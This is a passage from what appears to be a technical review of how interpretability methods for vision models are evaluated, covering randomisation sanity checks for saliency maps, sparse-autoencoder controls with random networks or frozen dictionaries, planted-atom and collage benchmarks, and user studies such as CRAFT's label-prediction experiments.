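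They conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer the gradient to guided backpropagation. That seems too favorable to guided backpropagation. The new result proves that its maps can depend on the weights, but for an ordinary ImageNet classifier they still look the same whether or not the classifier has been trained.

The similarity measure also affects the result. One common choice is SSIM, which compares two maps A and B patch by patch:

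SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

Here μ is a patch's average, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If the two maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the second factor. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proves that such noise scores close to the best possible. Speckled gradient maps therefore have an advantage unrelated to faithfulness. A method that passes on other measures can also score badly on SSIM. In the 2018 experiments on Inception v3, Grad-CAM's maps changed about as little by SSIM as those of guided backpropagation.

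The order of randomisation matters because the lower layers keep their trained weights until the end. If the first layer does not respond to a pixel, random layers above it cannot make the network respond to it, so a faithful map must give that pixel 0 before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose two equally large groups of neurons feed a unit with random weights, and every activation in one group is at least ten times every activation in the other. By Binder and colleagues' theorem, when the strong group's contribution is positive, the weak group contributes as much at most about 3% of the time.

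Networks with skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, change even less when a layer is randomised. After the researchers randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, its raw class scores still correlated with the original ones. A faithful map should therefore also stay similar, which would count against it in the test.

Binder and colleagues began with two kinds of test that gave conflicting results. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did badly under randomisation but beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients when the researchers blurred the highest-ranked regions. Five of the six researchers had helped to create LRP, and the team acknowledges that tests that damage the picture have their own faults. But their arguments about noise and lower layers do not depend on the blurring test. They recommend using randomisation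 only to check whether a map depends on the weights, not to rank methods that pass.

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test with a smooth version that starts randomising at the input end and averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the picture before comparing. Gradient maps then looked more alike before and after randomisation, as expected if noise had been helping them pass the test. But the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise explains a small part of the differences.

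Their efficient version drops the similarity measure. It randomises the whole network at once and calculates how much more complex the map becomes:

score = (ξ(random) − ξ(original)) / ξ(original)

The complexity ξ is the entropy of a histogram of the map's values, which is high when the values are spread over many bins. Using ξ avoids giving noise a better score for being uncorrelated, but it ignores where the values are. If randomisation moved all the importance from the left pixel to the right one, the histogram would be identical and the score would be 0, although the map had changed completely.

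### What a pass means

Researchers still use the weight test for new methods. In *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020), maps from a masking method became less similar to the originals as more layers were randomized. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity for its own maps and says this suggests that the marked regions are "indeed what the model sees".

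The test cannot support that conclusion. A method could compute the correct map for the two-pixel picture and then swap the pixels. It would pass because its maps depend on the weights, but it would always mark the wrong pixel. A method that returned new random noise every time would also pass, unless the test also compared two maps from the unchanged network.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

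For sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the equivalent question is whether the usual measures of quality get worse when the underlying network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the activations of each trained model and of several random versions. In one version, every weight came from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained weights in that part of the model.

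A language model then wrote a description of each sampled atom and used it to tell correctly marked words from incorrectly marked ones. The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model tested, but the gap was wider in small models. As a control, the researchers fed the trained model a new random vector for every word, so no word had a consistent meaning. The scores fell almost to chance, which shows the measure can detect some failures.

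A random network turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an SAE can find an atom for that word, and such an atom is easy to describe. To check for this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each atom's activity spread across different words. In trained networks the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if the atoms there represented more abstract things, while in random networks it stayed low. The standard scores did not detect this difference.

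There is also evidence that training matters more in other settings. Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess-playing models in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They used the language models Gemma 2 and Llama 3 and compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds:

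- **Frozen decoder:** the atoms are random directions that never change, and only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each atom can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights stay random, while the thresholds and the atoms learn.

The best restricted SAE scored 0.87 on interpretability, and the ordinary one scored 0.90. This score measures how well a language model could predict which texts activate an atom from a description of it. The next table gives other results for a BatchTopK SAE on one layer of Gemma 2. Probing measures how well a single atom predicts a concept such as a person's profession. Causal editing measures whether changing coefficients can make the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that people in Paris speak French.

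| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the restricted SAEs match the trained ones, but no single restricted SAE does so on every measure. The SAE with the frozen decoder comes closest on probing but does much worse on editing. Across two layers of Gemma 2 and one of Llama 3, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

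The soft-frozen atoms, which produced the closest match on editing, are also less random than they sound. An atom that must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction can still turn by 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its start. By comparison, two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The atoms can therefore learn a good deal. When the researchers tightened the limit to 0.95, which still allows a cosine of 0.31 with a perpendicular direction, the editing score fell only to 0.681 and the probing score to 0.637.

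The editing score may also be weak evidence that single atoms are meaningful. The procedure trains a mask to choose which of about 74,000 coefficients to swap, so it can succeed by combining many atoms that mean nothing individually. Explaining a label by naming three atoms requires each of them to mean something.

Even granting these objections, an interpretability score of 0.87 is weak evidence that training found the network's own parts if a dictionary held close to random directions can reach the same score. A new SAE should have to clearly beat such controls on each measure its designers rely on.

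### Carrying the result over to image classifiers

Both studies took their measurements on language models. Korznikov and colleagues also looked at SAEs for CLIP's image network, but compared trained and random ones only by eye. In two of the four layers, some trained atoms showed clearer concepts than random ones, but many in the other two layers were just as hard to interpret.

A random image network would probably still pass on colours and edges, and an SAE might turn these into atoms that people can name. To test this, one would need to train SAEs of the same design and size on a trained classifier and on a copy with random weights of the same scale, along with partly frozen SAEs on the trained classifier. One would then score them all on the same pictures, with pure noise as a further control. The scores should include how atoms respond to edited pictures, since Klotz and colleagues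 found that an untrained SAE on a trained image network hardly responded to edits. An untrained SAE is a weaker control than a partly frozen one, which can adapt its remaining parts to the data.

The most relevant measure for an explanation is how removing an atom changes the class score. Researchers can use it to compare a trained dictionary with a frozen one on the same classifier, but not to compare a trained classifier with a random one, because a random network's class scores do not reflect any ability to recognise objects.

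### Pictures with a known answer

Random controls can expose a bad explanation, but an explanation that passes them may still be wrong. Confirming that it is right requires a case with a known answer, which researchers usually create by building a task around that answer.

Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to MNIST digits. They trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the addition, each with 99% accuracy. Both networks were given the same pictures, so a map that always outlines everything must be wrong for at least one network. In the examples they show, the gradient and guided backpropagation both marked the digit for the first network and the shape for the second.

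They also paired small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon. One photograph in each pair came from five classes that determined the label, and the other from five classes that did not. After further training on the pairs, a ResNet18 reached about 77% accuracy. In the espresso example, both methods marked only the relevant photograph, whereas the maps of the original ResNet18 and of a random network marked both photographs.

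The evidence consists of selected examples, with no score over a test set. The known answer is also coarse, because it identifies which object should matter but not which part of it. A map that marks the espresso's saucer could therefore match the known answer even if the network used the foam. When the correct answer is "nothing added", there is no region to mark. The task determines what a network needs to be accurate, which is a more reliable guide to what the network uses when its accuracy is 99% than when it is 77%.

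### Planted atoms

Researchers can test a dictionary against a known answer by choosing the true atoms themselves. Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true atoms, and made each artificial activation by adding about 20 of them with random positive coefficients. They then gave four kinds of SAE the correct number of atoms and the correct sparsity. They measured recovery by comparing each true atom with the most similar atom the SAE had learned.

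In the easier setting, where all the planted atoms were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 planted atoms had a match with a cosine above 0.8.

In the more realistic setting, the most common atoms appeared in about one input in 16 and the rarest in one in 300,000. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the atoms while the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them common. The frequencies help explain how an SAE can miss more than half of the dictionary and still reconstruct its inputs almost as well. The most common 9% of atoms account for about 59% of all atom uses, and the rarest 57% for only about 1%. This is a serious weakness for explaining mistakes, since an unusual error such as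 the astronaut's "shovel" may depend on a rare combination of cues.

The planted atoms appear independently of one another, whereas stripes and zebras tend to appear together. On SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with correlated atoms, TopK again came closest to the planted atoms. But its lead did not carry over to real activations, where restricted TopK SAEs were competitive with a fully trained one, just as restricted SAEs of the other designs had been.

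A known-answer test uses data built to suit the method, so a failure is informative. Passing shows only that the method can find atoms when the activations are sparse sums of fixed directions. It does not show that a classifier's activations have that form, and curved concepts such as hue suggest that some do not.

### Collages

A test in the Archetypal SAE paper comes closer to real images, because the activations come from a real network. Fel and colleagues made twelve sets of 2,000 collages. Each collage shows four objects, such as gems, from a set of between 9 and 20. They ran the collages through a pretrained vision model and trained dictionaries with exactly as many atoms as there were objects. The score for object j is the accuracy of the best single atom with the best threshold:

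accuracyⱼ = max over atoms i and thresholds λ of P((zᵢ > λ) = yⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the atom's coefficient, and yⱼ indicates whether the object is present. Averaged over the sets, TopK SAEs scored 0.81–0.83 on four vision models, and Archetypal SAEs scored 0.95–0.96.

An atom that never exceeds its threshold is still right whenever the object is absent. If each collage contains four of c equally common objects, such an atom scores 1 − 4/c, which is 0.56 for 9 objects and 0.80 for 20. A score of 0.81 is therefore barely above the baseline for 20 objects, while 0.95 is well above it.

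The Archetypal SAE's lead is good evidence that it separates objects the others mix together, at least when it has the right number of atoms, which nobody knows for photographs. The benchmark also measures whether an atom tracks an object in the picture, but a network can represent an object without using it for any label.

The weights of a classifier's last layer give a direction for each class, and these directions certainly affect its labels. Fel and colleagues also compared atoms with these class directions in ResNet50, where the best match averaged 0.23–0.33 for TopK and about 0.62 for the relaxed Archetypal SAE. But the Archetypal score was nearly the same with 512 atoms as with 32,000. Since 512 atoms cannot provide a separate match for each of 1,000 classes, much of that score may come from directions that many classes share. An atom matching a shared direction would do little to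 explain why the network chose "shovel" over another label.

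## Experiments with people

Deletion curves and random controls compare an explanation with the network without involving a user. An explanation could do well on all of them and still not help a person understand why the network labelled the astronaut a "shovel". Experiments with people test whether an explanation helps, but they measure different outcomes, and success at one does not imply success at another. Some test whether people can recognise what an atom stands for, and others test whether people can predict the classifier's output for a new picture. A few test whether people get better at a task of their own, such as diagnosing a skin lesion.

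Differences in experiment design also make results hard to compare. *Explainability in Focus*, by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, summarises a 2025 seminar where participants discussed standardised measures and reusable experiment designs. Researchers have already reused one such design to compare heatmaps with atoms.

### Predicting the classifier

Colin, Fel and colleagues, in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), reason that a person who has grasped a classifier's rule should be able to apply it to unfamiliar pictures. Their experiment has three rounds, each with two steps:

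1. The participant studies five pictures, each with the classifier's label and an explanation.
2. The participant predicts the classifier's label for seven new pictures without seeing any explanations, but can look back at the earlier examples.

The correct answer is the classifier's output, even when that output is wrong. The second step leaves out the explanations because they could reveal the label. For example, a heatmap that spelled out the label would allow perfect predictions without teaching participants anything about the classifier.

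The score, called utility, compares people who studied explanations with people who saw only the pictures and labels:

utility = average accuracy with explanations / average accuracy without explanations

A utility of 1 means that the explanations made no difference. A control group saw heatmaps of visually striking regions, computed without the classifier, in case any heatmap at all makes people pay more attention. Each participant saw only one kind of explanation. The study recruited 1,150 people online and analysed data from 723, about 30 for each condition in each of three tasks:

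- **Husky or wolf:** the classifier judges by the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. It gets half the pictures wrong, so knowing the animals does not help.
- **Leaves:** the classifier separates two plant families that people cannot tell apart by leaf shape, so participants have to notice details such as veins and leaf edges.
- **Kit fox or red fox:** a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet often confuses the two species, and again half its labels are wrong.

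### CRAFT against heatmaps

Fel and colleagues used the same design to test CRAFT, which shows typical crops for each atom and maps of where each atom appears in the image. They also tested ACE and a concepts-only version of CRAFT, which shows the crops without the maps. The table gives the utility of each explanation.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
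| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control heatmap | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

CRAFT did best by a wide margin on the husky task. Its participants predicted 94.5% of the labels correctly, compared with 82.5% for Grad-CAM and 61.6% without explanations. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, the highest possible utility was 1.62. CRAFT probably did better because a set of crops that all show snow makes it clear that the snow mattered, while a heatmap over the ground could indicate either the snow or the animal's paws.

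The comparison was not fully randomised. The figures for the heatmaps and for no explanation are identical to those of Colin and colleagues, so Fel and colleagues seem to have compared new participants with the groups from the earlier study. Their groups were also small, with 22 to 32 people each. Fel and colleagues describe the improvement on two tasks as significant but report no significance test for the utility scores. A lead of 12 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, but differences between the two studies' participants could account for part of it.

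On the leaves, participants did about equally well with CRAFT and with the best heatmaps. They averaged 86.1% with CRAFT and 85.0% with SmoothGrad, a difference of about a quarter of a picture per person out of 21 test pictures. Even if everyone were equally good at the task, chance alone would typically separate two groups of this size by about 2 points. The order also changed between rounds, with the plain gradient leading in the second (88.7%) and the concepts-only version of CRAFT in the third (89.4%).

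### The foxes

None of the explanations helped people predict the labels for the foxes. People without explanations predicted 59.9% of the labels correctly, and those who saw the plain gradient did equally well. Accuracy was 52.2% with CRAFT, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and 47.0% with ACE. Without a significance test, it is unclear whether the atoms misled people or merely failed to help.

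The result counts against a common argument for atoms. Colin and colleagues had found the same failure with heatmaps. To explain it, they used an automatic measure of perceptual similarity to compare the regions highlighted for the two classes. Heatmaps tended to be less useful when the regions looked more alike, and the regions were very similar for the foxes with every method. They therefore suggested that users also need to know what the classifier responds to in a region.

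CRAFT is meant to supply that information, but it did not help either. Crops of kit fox ears and red fox ears may look nearly the same to someone who does not know which difference to look for, and the crops do not mark it. Fifteen examples may also be too few to learn a subtle rule. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Concept explanations also failed in an experiment by Sixt and colleagues, who used artificial pictures so that they knew which attributes influenced the classifier, and asked participants to identify those attributes. Colin and colleagues report that neither concept explanations nor counterfactual explanations, which show how a picture would have to change to get another label, were more useful than no explanation.

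### What the maps add to the atoms

Fel and colleagues included the concepts-only condition to compare CRAFT fairly with ACE, which does not locate its concepts in the picture being explained. CRAFT without maps had a higher utility than ACE on all three tasks. The two methods differ in how they cut up the pictures, extract the atoms and rank them, so the experiment cannot show which differences mattered.

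On the husky task, crops alone gave 84.8% accuracy, close to Grad-CAM's 82.5%, and adding the maps raised it to 94.5%. The maps in the paper's main example come from applying Grad-CAM to individual atoms, so the husky result suggests that atoms and saliency maps work better together than either does alone. The maps made little difference on the leaves and none on the foxes.

Full CRAFT also gives people more to look at than a single heatmap. To test whether the atoms themselves helped, one could give another group a heatmap and the same number of ordinary example crops from the class.

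### Faithfulness scores and usefulness

In the same experiments, Colin and colleagues compared each heatmap method's utility with its deletion test score and found at most a weak relationship, possibly a negative one. On the husky and leaf tasks, some of the methods that looked most faithful were among the least useful to people.

This is weak evidence against faithfulness as a goal, because the comparison covers only six methods on three tasks and deletion scores partly measure how a network reacts to damaged pictures. Even so, a good deletion score does not replace a test with users.

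The best heatmap also depends on the task. Only Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no explanation on the husky task, and only the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were on the leaf task. Coarse maps may be enough to show that a classifier uses the background, while finer ones are needed to show veins and leaf edges. Colin and colleagues also estimated each heatmap's complexity from how well it compressed as a JPEG. Simpler maps were more useful on the husky task, but the results for the leaves were inconclusive.

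### Finding the intruder

Other experiments test whether the pictures that represent an atom make sense together. In CRAFT's intruder test, people saw five crops from one class. Four illustrated the same atom and one came from a different atom, so guessing would find the intruder 20% of the time. Each participant did 15 trials with ordinary atoms and 15 with the narrower atoms that CRAFT gets by splitting an ordinary atom at an earlier layer.

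The volunteers were 36 people who work in machine learning and 37 who do not. The experts found the intruder in 70.2% of the trials with ordinary atoms and 74.8% of those with narrower ones, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.18). The non-experts found it in 61.1% and 67.0% of trials, respectively (p = 0.043). Both kinds of atom were therefore far more coherent than random groups of crops, but splitting atoms into narrower ones helped only a little.

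In a second test, participants saw a crop that belonged both to an atom and to one of its narrower parts, and chose which of the two groups suited it better. Experts chose the narrower group 76.1% of the time, and the other participants 75.0%. Part of this preference would appear regardless of how the atoms were found, because a narrower group tends to contain pictures more like the crop.

Neither test asked participants about the classifier's output, so the results show that the atoms are coherent, but not that they explain the classifier's decisions. Atoms from an untrained network might also pass these tests, since the atoms mostly grouped crops by colour when Fel and colleagues ran CRAFT on a ResNet50 with random weights.

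### Atoms compared with neurons

Explanations could also use the network's own neurons as their parts, without learning a dictionary. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested whether people find atoms easier to recognise than neurons. They recruited 481 people for three experiments, and 392 completed them successfully. In each trial, the participant saw nine pictures that strongly activated a neuron or atom, nine contrasting pictures and two new ones. The participant then chose the new picture that shared a pattern with the first nine. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

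The researchers started with 80 neurons from each network. For each neuron, they took the 300 pictures that activated it most and used CRAFT to learn ten atoms from the activations of that neuron's layer. They then kept the atom that was most often the strongest in those pictures.

In the first experiment, participants could answer some trials correctly without recognising any pattern. For example, if the contrasting pictures all showed monkeys, they could reject the new picture that showed a monkey. The other two experiments therefore used contrasting pictures from the same or related ImageNet categories. The table shows how often participants chose correctly.

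| Network | Contrasting pictures | Atoms | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Any category | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| ResNet50 | Matched categories | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| VGG-16 | Matched categories | 81.5% | 77.1% |

Atoms did significantly better than neurons in all three experiments. The differences look small partly because guessing gives 50% accuracy. If people guess when they miss the pattern, 85.1% accuracy with atoms means they recognised it in about 70% of trials, compared with 52% for neurons. Atoms from later layers were easier to recognise than atoms from earlier ones, while neurons showed no significant trend. This fits the idea that later layers store more patterns than they have neurons.

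ResNet50 was significantly easier to interpret than VGG-16 when people judged atoms, but not when they judged neurons. Ranking networks by the interpretability of their neurons alone could therefore be misleading.

The researchers also used gradient times input to check whether the atoms mattered to the class score. The atoms mattered about as much as the corresponding neurons in ResNet50, and slightly more in VGG-16. The patterns people recognised therefore did contribute to the networks' classifications, although this check has the usual weaknesses of a gradient method.

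The selection may have favoured atoms, because the researchers chose each atom as the most common of ten candidates but had only one candidate for each neuron. They found that matching the categories only partly solved the monkey problem. The pictures for each unit came from its 150 strongest activations, so the results provide little evidence about its weaker ones. The researchers did not include a heatmap condition or ask participants to predict the classifier's output.

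Methods other than sparse coding can also be easier to interpret than neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) finds that neurons in AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, are harder to interpret than principal components, which do not give a sparse code. Neurons may be a poor choice of part, so an advantage over them is weak evidence that a method produces good explanations.

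### Matching and reading concepts

Elisha and colleagues tested ConEx against ACE and MCD with 58 people. Participants saw a picture with one concept highlighted and had to find the same concept among five candidates from the same class, each illustrated by ten typical examples. They could choose up to three candidates or none. They also marked which concepts they recognised and described those in one or two words.

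| Method | Correct match | Concepts recognised | Agreement between descriptions of the same concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 72.1% | 70.5% | 0.52 |
| ACE | 58.5% | 49.5% | 0.41 |
| MCD | 34.3% | 62.3% | 0.47 |

The agreement score measures how similar the descriptions were in meaning. Even within this study, the measures ranked ACE and MCD differently. ACE did clearly better on matching, but MCD's concepts had a higher recognition rate, though that difference was not significant.

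ConEx gets its concepts from a language model, so they should be easy to recognise. In a separate task, participants rated how well sets of ConEx concepts corresponded to their classes, giving an average of 8.5 out of 10. This rating measures plausibility, not faithfulness. The matching test had no heatmap condition and did not ask people to predict labels. The small survey by Chiaburu and colleagues asked people to predict where an atom would be active, so it also measured only how well they understood the atom.

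People can also misread the display itself. In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) showed 24 people heatmaps, prototypes (important regions from training pictures) and lists of concepts for a bird classifier. The concept list was a bar chart of importance values with absent concepts crossed out, and it confused 16 participants. Six of them worked out what it meant by changing parts of the bird and watching how the chart and the label responded. Others found these edits overwhelming because several things could change at once.

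Participants preferred an interactive version that named a bird part, or showed its position, when they pointed at the explanation. However, no version significantly raised ratings of how well people understood the model. The explanations were mock-ups, so the study tested how people read them, not whether they are faithful. With only 24 participants, the study could also have missed a moderate effect.

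### Doing a task better

Predicting a classifier's behavior helps people find its faults, but many users want help with their own tasks. In 2017, Qi and colleagues reported that the Sparse Reconstruction Autoencoder did better than single saliency maps in a study with people and improved participants' performance on a difficult classification task. This is some of the most direct evidence for explaining a network through several learned parts. But several parts also give people more information than one heatmap does, so the benefit may not come from the way the autoencoder learns them.

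*SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) replaces the heatmap with a drawing, turning a photograph into a few strokes that emphasise the concepts behind the predicted label. In its studies, people interpreted these sketches of facial expressions more quickly than saliency maps. The sketches also better supported lay people diagnosing skin lesions. Because the method combines human-defined concepts with saliency maps and does not use sparse coding, these results support adding concepts to a heatmap but are not evidence for learning a dictionary.

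Its training objective shows why a helpful picture may still be a poor explanation. The method adjusts the strokes to minimise

−cos(sketch, photograph) − λ₁ cos(sketch, predicted label) + λ₂ × curvature

Here cos is the cosine similarity between CLIP representations, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight the other two terms. The second term pulls the sketch towards the predicted label, even if that label is wrong. If the classifier mistook an angry face for a surprised one, the sketch could make the face look more surprised. Zhang and colleagues describe their method as a plausible rationalisation, not an account of the network's internal mechanism.

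### Trusting an explanation too much

A convincing explanation can increase people's confidence without improving their judgment, and could make them accept a wrong label. Whether people over-trust explanations is therefore a separate question from whether they understand them.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested four explanation methods, including Grad-CAM, with nearly 1,000 participants. In one task, people saw four possible labels for a picture, each with its own explanation, and had to pick the correct one. The explanations increased trust even in wrong predictions and were too similar for people to tell right labels from wrong ones. Colin and colleagues object that the study simplified some of the explanations, which makes comparisons between methods unfair, but this does not remove the concern about trust. None of the four methods used sparse coding, so the study does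 not show whether atoms would cause more or less over-trust.

The prediction experiments provide indirect evidence through control heatmaps that contained no information about the classifier. People who saw these heatmaps did slightly worse than people without explanations on the husky and fox tasks (utility 0.95 and 0.94) but slightly better on the leaves (1.02), and Colin and colleagues report no significant harm. Their conclusion that a wrong explanation is worse than none is therefore stronger than the data allow.

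Explanations can also lower people's trust in a classifier that doesn't deserve it. Colin and colleagues recount an earlier study in which Ribeiro and colleagues asked people whether they trusted a biased husky classifier before and after seeing explanations. The explanations helped people notice the bias. CRAFT's high score on a similar task suggests that atoms can also expose an obvious shortcut, but its experiments measured participants' accuracy and not their confidence. It would be important to know whether participants realized they were guessing on the fox task, where those using CRAFT did little better than chance.
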